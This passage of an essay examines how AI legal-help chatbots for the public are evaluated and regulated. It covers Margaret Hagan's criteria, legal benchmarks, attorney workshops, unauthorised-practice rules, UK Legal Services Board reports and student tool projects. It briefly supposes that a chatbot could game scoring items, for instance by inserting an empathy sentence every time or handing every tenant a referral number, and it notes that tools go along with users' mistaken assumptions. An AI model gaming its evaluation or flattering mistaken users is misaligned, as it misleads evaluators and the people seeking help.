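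This supports the five experts who wanted chatbots to ask questions, but it is harder to reconcile with empowerment. One attorney found Claude Fable 5's very specific steps "[w]orrying in its certainty", because the steps led people to act alone in cases they would rarely win. Hagan's criteria reward specific steps, so her experts and these attorneys may disagree on this point. Forty conversations, some with old models, aren't enough to settle the question, and nobody compared the advice with having no help at all.

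Hagan's experts gave plain language a 6, but even a benchmark designed for the public can reward legal terminology. In *Pub-LawBench*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tests for rewarding answers that only lawyers can use. Their example of a better answer tells a tenant with a broken heater to send the landlord written notice and not simply to stop paying rent. But part of their own score rises with the number and variety of legal terms in an answer, and their prompts ask for a professional legal style.

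### Scoring empathy and empowerment

Hagan hopes that software will eventually apply many of her criteria, and told Poggio that the field needs "engineer-friendly" benchmarks. Some criteria are well suited to this, such as whether an answer includes a working link to a form. Researchers can also test elicitation by hiding a fact and seeing whether the chatbot asks for it. Steenhuis and Harvey did this in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (2026) with a tool that refers people to lawyers. The tool asked a question that would bring out the hidden fact in 69% of 200 scenarios, but in only 2 of the 20 involving domestic violence.

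Judgements of quality are less reliable. Steenhuis and Harvey also had a small AI model grade the tool's questions for relevance and readability, which they describe as consistent with Hagan's 2023 rubric. After they added detailed rules about plain wording, the share that passed rose from 84% to 90%. An experienced attorney saw no such improvement. The attorney preferred the earlier version 79 times and the later one 64 times, but mostly liked neither. This comparison used only one attorney and one small model. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's scores rose and fell almost exactly in line with experts' scores but were consistently about 15% higher. Because its scores are too high, a model like this can be used to rank chatbots but should not be used to decide which ones pass.

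Neither study measured empathy, which is probably harder to assess. Hagan's experts disagreed about how much it matters, and reviewers may also disagree about whether an answer has it. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India (2025)*, a human expert's legal advice scored lower than every AI model's. The study suggests that the scoring favoured detail over empathy and practical relevance. But the human's advice may also have been worse, and a single overall score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

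One remedy is to score specific items for each case instead of a broad quality. *PLawBench (2026)*, which covers legal consultations with the public, has an average of 8.7 scoring items per case. Models gain points for follow-up questions about facts that affect the legal outcome and lose points for irrelevant ones, such as asking the person's gender when it makes no difference. An empathy item for an eviction case could be whether the answer acknowledges that the tenant may lose their home. Reviewers would agree on this more easily than on empathy in general, but a chatbot could learn to insert the sentence every time.

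Empowerment is an effect on the reader, so researchers can't measure it by examining an answer's text. They could ask tenants whether the answer made them feel able to act, but a confident wrong answer would also be rated highly. A better measure is whether the tenants filed the right form on time. Stanford University announced in August 2026 that a team including Hagan's lab would run real-world trials of AI error checks, referrals to legal help and redesigned notices for people without lawyers.

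## What she asks of companies, legal experts and regulators

In her 2024 article, Hagan's advice to companies and policymakers is mainly about whom to listen to. Her advice on what to build, measure and regulate appears mostly in her May 2024 interview with Poggio and her later study, *Measuring What Matters*.

### Companies

Users in the later study wanted what Hagan calls a "legal GPS", a tool that identifies a person's legal problem, gives the next steps, and links to the right forms and local services. She asks developers to build this, and legal aid groups to check any tool they offer the public against the same requirements. The people the students interviewed also wanted links and local answers.

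A company can improve the next steps and local information its chatbot gives on its own, for instance by having the chatbot ask where the user lives, but referrals only work if someone answers the phone. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a legal aid group that worked with Hagan's lab in 2026 and runs its housing line for only part of the week. Many callers hang up while on hold. A chatbot could meet the criterion for referrals by giving every tenant that number, even if many of them never got help.

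Hagan told Poggio that researchers should push companies to improve by regularly auditing ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots and ranking them on new standards for legal help. Engineers would then have a clear target. But a company whose chatbot answers questions on every subject may care little about its legal help ranking unless customers or regulators do.

### Legal experts

Hagan asks those who help people every day, such as legal aid lawyers and court help staff, to define and rate quality, though she doesn't want experts to speak for the public. These experts can judge things the public can't, such as which mistakes are most likely to lose someone their case.

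A 2026 student project at the lab shows the value of this. The team was building a chatbot that drafts letters asking landlords to make changes for tenants with disabilities. An early version let tenants choose how long the landlord had to respond, and distressed users in testing began demanding changes within 24 hours. The legal aid group pointed out that the response period was a legal matter, not a preference, so the team removed the option.

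Experts can also be right about what the public wants. The legal aid group with the housing line rejected a web chat because it believed its callers would not use one, and later testing supported that view. Hagan and Al Haider now advise developers to assume that such partners are right about how people will behave. They also want the organisation that carries the professional liability to decide what "safe" and "good" mean.

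This gives experts more authority than the 2024 article implies. The difference may be partly due to the kind of expert involved, since a paralegal who takes tenants' calls all day probably knows more about tenants than a bar official does. Even so, users have less room to overrule professionals.

### Regulators

In *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (2023), Hagan argued that public policy should focus less on whether AI can pass legal exams than on whether it can help the millions of people with housing, debt or family problems. Building on this, she later proposed that regulators require companies to disclose how their tools generate answers and whether legal experts have reviewed them. She also proposed that they audit the answers for systematic errors and prevent tools from deterring people who need legal aid from seeking it.

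Hagan has less direct evidence for her proposals on audits and disclosure than for her advice to companies. Her study found harmful errors, which is a reason to audit, but it did not test whether audits or disclosure lead to better answers. In her summary of the study, she does not name an agency to carry out the audits or a penalty for failing one.

Audits would at least produce information that is now scarce. *There is no free benchmark* (2026) reports that little public information exists on how often even the research tools that companies sell to lawyers invent law, decline to answer or go along with a user's mistaken assumption.

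### Unauthorised practice of law

American regulators already judge legal help by whether someone without a licence is giving legal advice. Hagan objects that the result does not necessarily match what consumers need or what happens to them. She told Poggio that such rules predate the current wave of AI, and that her most productive discussions were about regulatory strategy and better quality.

The test relies on a distinction between legal information, which unlicensed people may generally give, and advice on a particular case. Court clerks in Texas, for example, may explain how to file a small claims action but may not say whether a civil action would be better. The line is not always clear. A Connecticut court once found that a man had crossed it by publishing a booklet about trusts and tax.

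The distinction between legal information and legal advice also has little to do with accuracy. A chatbot that gives every tenant in a state the wrong deadline probably passes the test, because it is only providing information. If it correctly urges a particular tenant to file a response today, it may be giving unlicensed advice.

The case for licensing is that most people cannot judge legal advice for themselves, as with the students' participants who accepted a number of days without question. Lawyers have to qualify before advising anyone, so the check comes before any harm. A client who gets negligent advice can also sue. An audit might show that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, but that doesn't help a tenant who got one of the wrong answers.

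How convincing this is depends on what the tenant would do without the chatbot. A ban protects tenants who would see a lawyer instead. But low-income Americans usually have no other help, and a ban protects them only from advice that is worse than none. Some advice is that bad, as the risks of withholding rent show, but a rule against all advice also takes away the good advice.

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked legal experts how far a chatbot should go in answering legal questions. In August 2023, they held seven online workshops with 20 people, mostly practising attorneys, law professors and law students in the United States. The researchers had collected 33 realistic questions, some from Reddit's legal advice forum, on subjects such as housing, employment, family law and criminal procedure. Each expert chose two to four questions and decided how a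 chatbot should respond. They could pick from seven kinds of response, ranging from giving a content warning or refusing to answer to recommending specific actions, or write their own. They then discussed their reasons.

Most of the experts preferred responses that gave relevant information without a definite judgement. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose to recommend actions. Some also said that a chatbot should not predict who would win or weigh the pros and cons of a course of action. Opinions varied, and the experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers.

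The experts raised two problems that Hagan's criteria do not cover and that an audit of a chatbot's answers would not detect. Conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent could obtain them through a court order. AI companies also use disclaimers to avoid the liability that a lawyer would have for bad advice.

These results seem to contradict the ratings of Hagan's experts, who scored clear steps highly. One reason may be that her experts worked with people who have no lawyer, while most of the workshop participants were attorneys, academics or students. Hagan also asked what would benefit or protect users, whereas Cheong and colleagues asked which response was appropriate, a wording that prompts lawyers to think about professional rules.

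The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. A Texas clerk could probably explain a step such as "You respond by filing a form called an answer", whereas "stop paying your rent" is a recommendation. And some experts in both studies wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions.

Cheong and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, acknowledge that they did not consult users. A company can therefore learn from their workshops what makes lawyers uncomfortable, but not what a tenant loses when a chatbot withholds a recommendation.

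*Certifying Legal AI Assistants* (2024) proposes, as a compromise, requiring AI tools to be certified before people without lawyers could use them in court cases. This would keep licensing's advance check but apply it to the tool. The certifying body could use criteria like Hagan's.

### Without a general ban: England and Wales

In England and Wales, the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised professionals. Most legal advice needs no licence, so a chatbot can usually give it lawfully. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators there, commissioned two reports on how well people are protected when they use such tools.

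Researchers at o-x.ai examined 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions for the Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026). Only 18 were binding regulations, while 135 were guidance. Existing standards generally place duties on a lawyer, who is assumed to stand between the AI system and the consumer. When someone uses a chatbot directly, those duties may not apply to anyone.

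The researchers found little on complaints or on referring people to human help, which Hagan asks companies to provide, and least of all on how to recognise vulnerable users. In practice, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft serve as standards, and the companies can change them at will. Consumer and advice bodies produced only four of the 234 documents. This fits Hagan's complaint about who gets to speak for the public, although other organisations may have consulted the public.

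For the second report, Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, asked the public directly. They recruited mainly from a panel of people who had used legal services. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 60 people attended workshops in London, Manchester and Cardiff, 40 joined a two-week online discussion, and 1,000 answered a survey. Five conditions for accepting AI, or "red lines", emerged:

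- a minimum guarantee of accuracy
- no consequential action without informed consent
- some human oversight
- redress for harm
- protection of personal information (in places, the report has the broader "user safety" instead)

The survey included a story about David, a warehouse worker whose employer refuses him sick pay and who downloads a free AI assistant. At that point in the story, 87% of respondents expected the assistant to keep up with at least the important changes in the law, and 89% expected it to have a complaints process. The assistant turns out not to keep up with these changes or have a complaints process. It relies partly on law that is outdated, American or Australian, and David loses his case.

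When asked to choose, 57% of respondents preferred mandatory regulation and 24% preferred a voluntary quality mark. Asked about a strict minimum standard, 47% thought it would protect users, while 28% thought it would limit innovation and keep affordable tools from people who need them. Among respondents from ethnic minorities, 45% thought it would limit innovation and access and 33% thought it would protect users. Those aged 18 to 34 were almost evenly split. A regulator who follows Hagan's advice to listen to community members will therefore hear different views from different communities.

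The stories of AI tools causing harm may have increased support for regulation. The survey also reached people with experience of legal services, but 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support (Legal Services Board, 2026). These people might accept more risk to get some help, or they might be less able to spot a bad answer and need more protection.

Keating and Gosling acknowledge that the red lines would be hard to enforce. They see a large gap between expected and actual accuracy, partly because legal reasoning involves interpretation, and they warn that extra safeguards could make cheap tools more expensive.

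The Legal Services Board has not yet turned the findings into binding rules. When it published both reports in June 2026, it also joined the AI Growth Lab, a government scheme in which companies test products under supervision before they go on sale. Its chief executive, Richard Orpin, said in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that the Board would consider "targeted and proportionate action".

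Hagan wants regulators to judge tools by what happens to consumers, which would require following people over time. The Board notes in its AI plan for 2026–27 that little research of this kind exists on how people move between chatbots, advice organisations and lawyers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27*.

### How far the lab's own standards have got

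From January to June 2026, five student teams in Hagan's course worked with three legal aid groups on AI tools and on standards for judging them. Hagan and Al Haider gave the teams five "gates" that a tool should pass: it has to be accurate, usable by its intended users, safe under human supervision, practical for the organisation to adopt, and possible to maintain after the students leave. Passing the first three is probably enough for a trial with real cases. By the summer, none of the five tools was ready for wide release.

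The students had hoped the legal aid groups would give them a checklist for accuracy and safety, but nobody had one. The experts relied on judgement built up over years, so the teams spent hours going through examples with them and writing down what made each one good or bad.

When two experienced experts reviewed the same invented eviction notices for legal defects, they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the AI model, so neither expert's labels could serve as an answer key. A regulator auditing chatbots on similar questions would have to settle such disagreements first, or some of the "errors" it found would only be differences of opinion.

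The team working on the housing phone line concluded that the tool should fail if it turns away an eligible caller, no matter how smoothly the call goes. The team wrote its scoring rules before showing them to the paralegals who would supervise the tool, and later thought it should have involved the paralegals from the start.

Another team set out to build a tool that tenants could use by themselves, sometimes days before a lockout, to reopen eviction cases they had lost by missing a deadline. But the team's tests suggested that people under stress trust polished text too readily, and a tenant cannot tell whether a sworn statement meets the legal standard. The team therefore redesigned the tool for trained staff. It concluded that "better than nothing" can justify building a tool but not releasing it without supervision, which is close to the argument for licensing.

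A tool for staff may still benefit tenants if it lets a legal aid office take more cases. The Nuffield Foundation similarly says that, across the justice system, one group's gain from AI often depends on another's.

The lab is now publishing the teams' standards, test cases and designs on a site called Legal Help Commons, where other organisations can reuse or criticise them. It labels each item as ready, drafted or not yet started.
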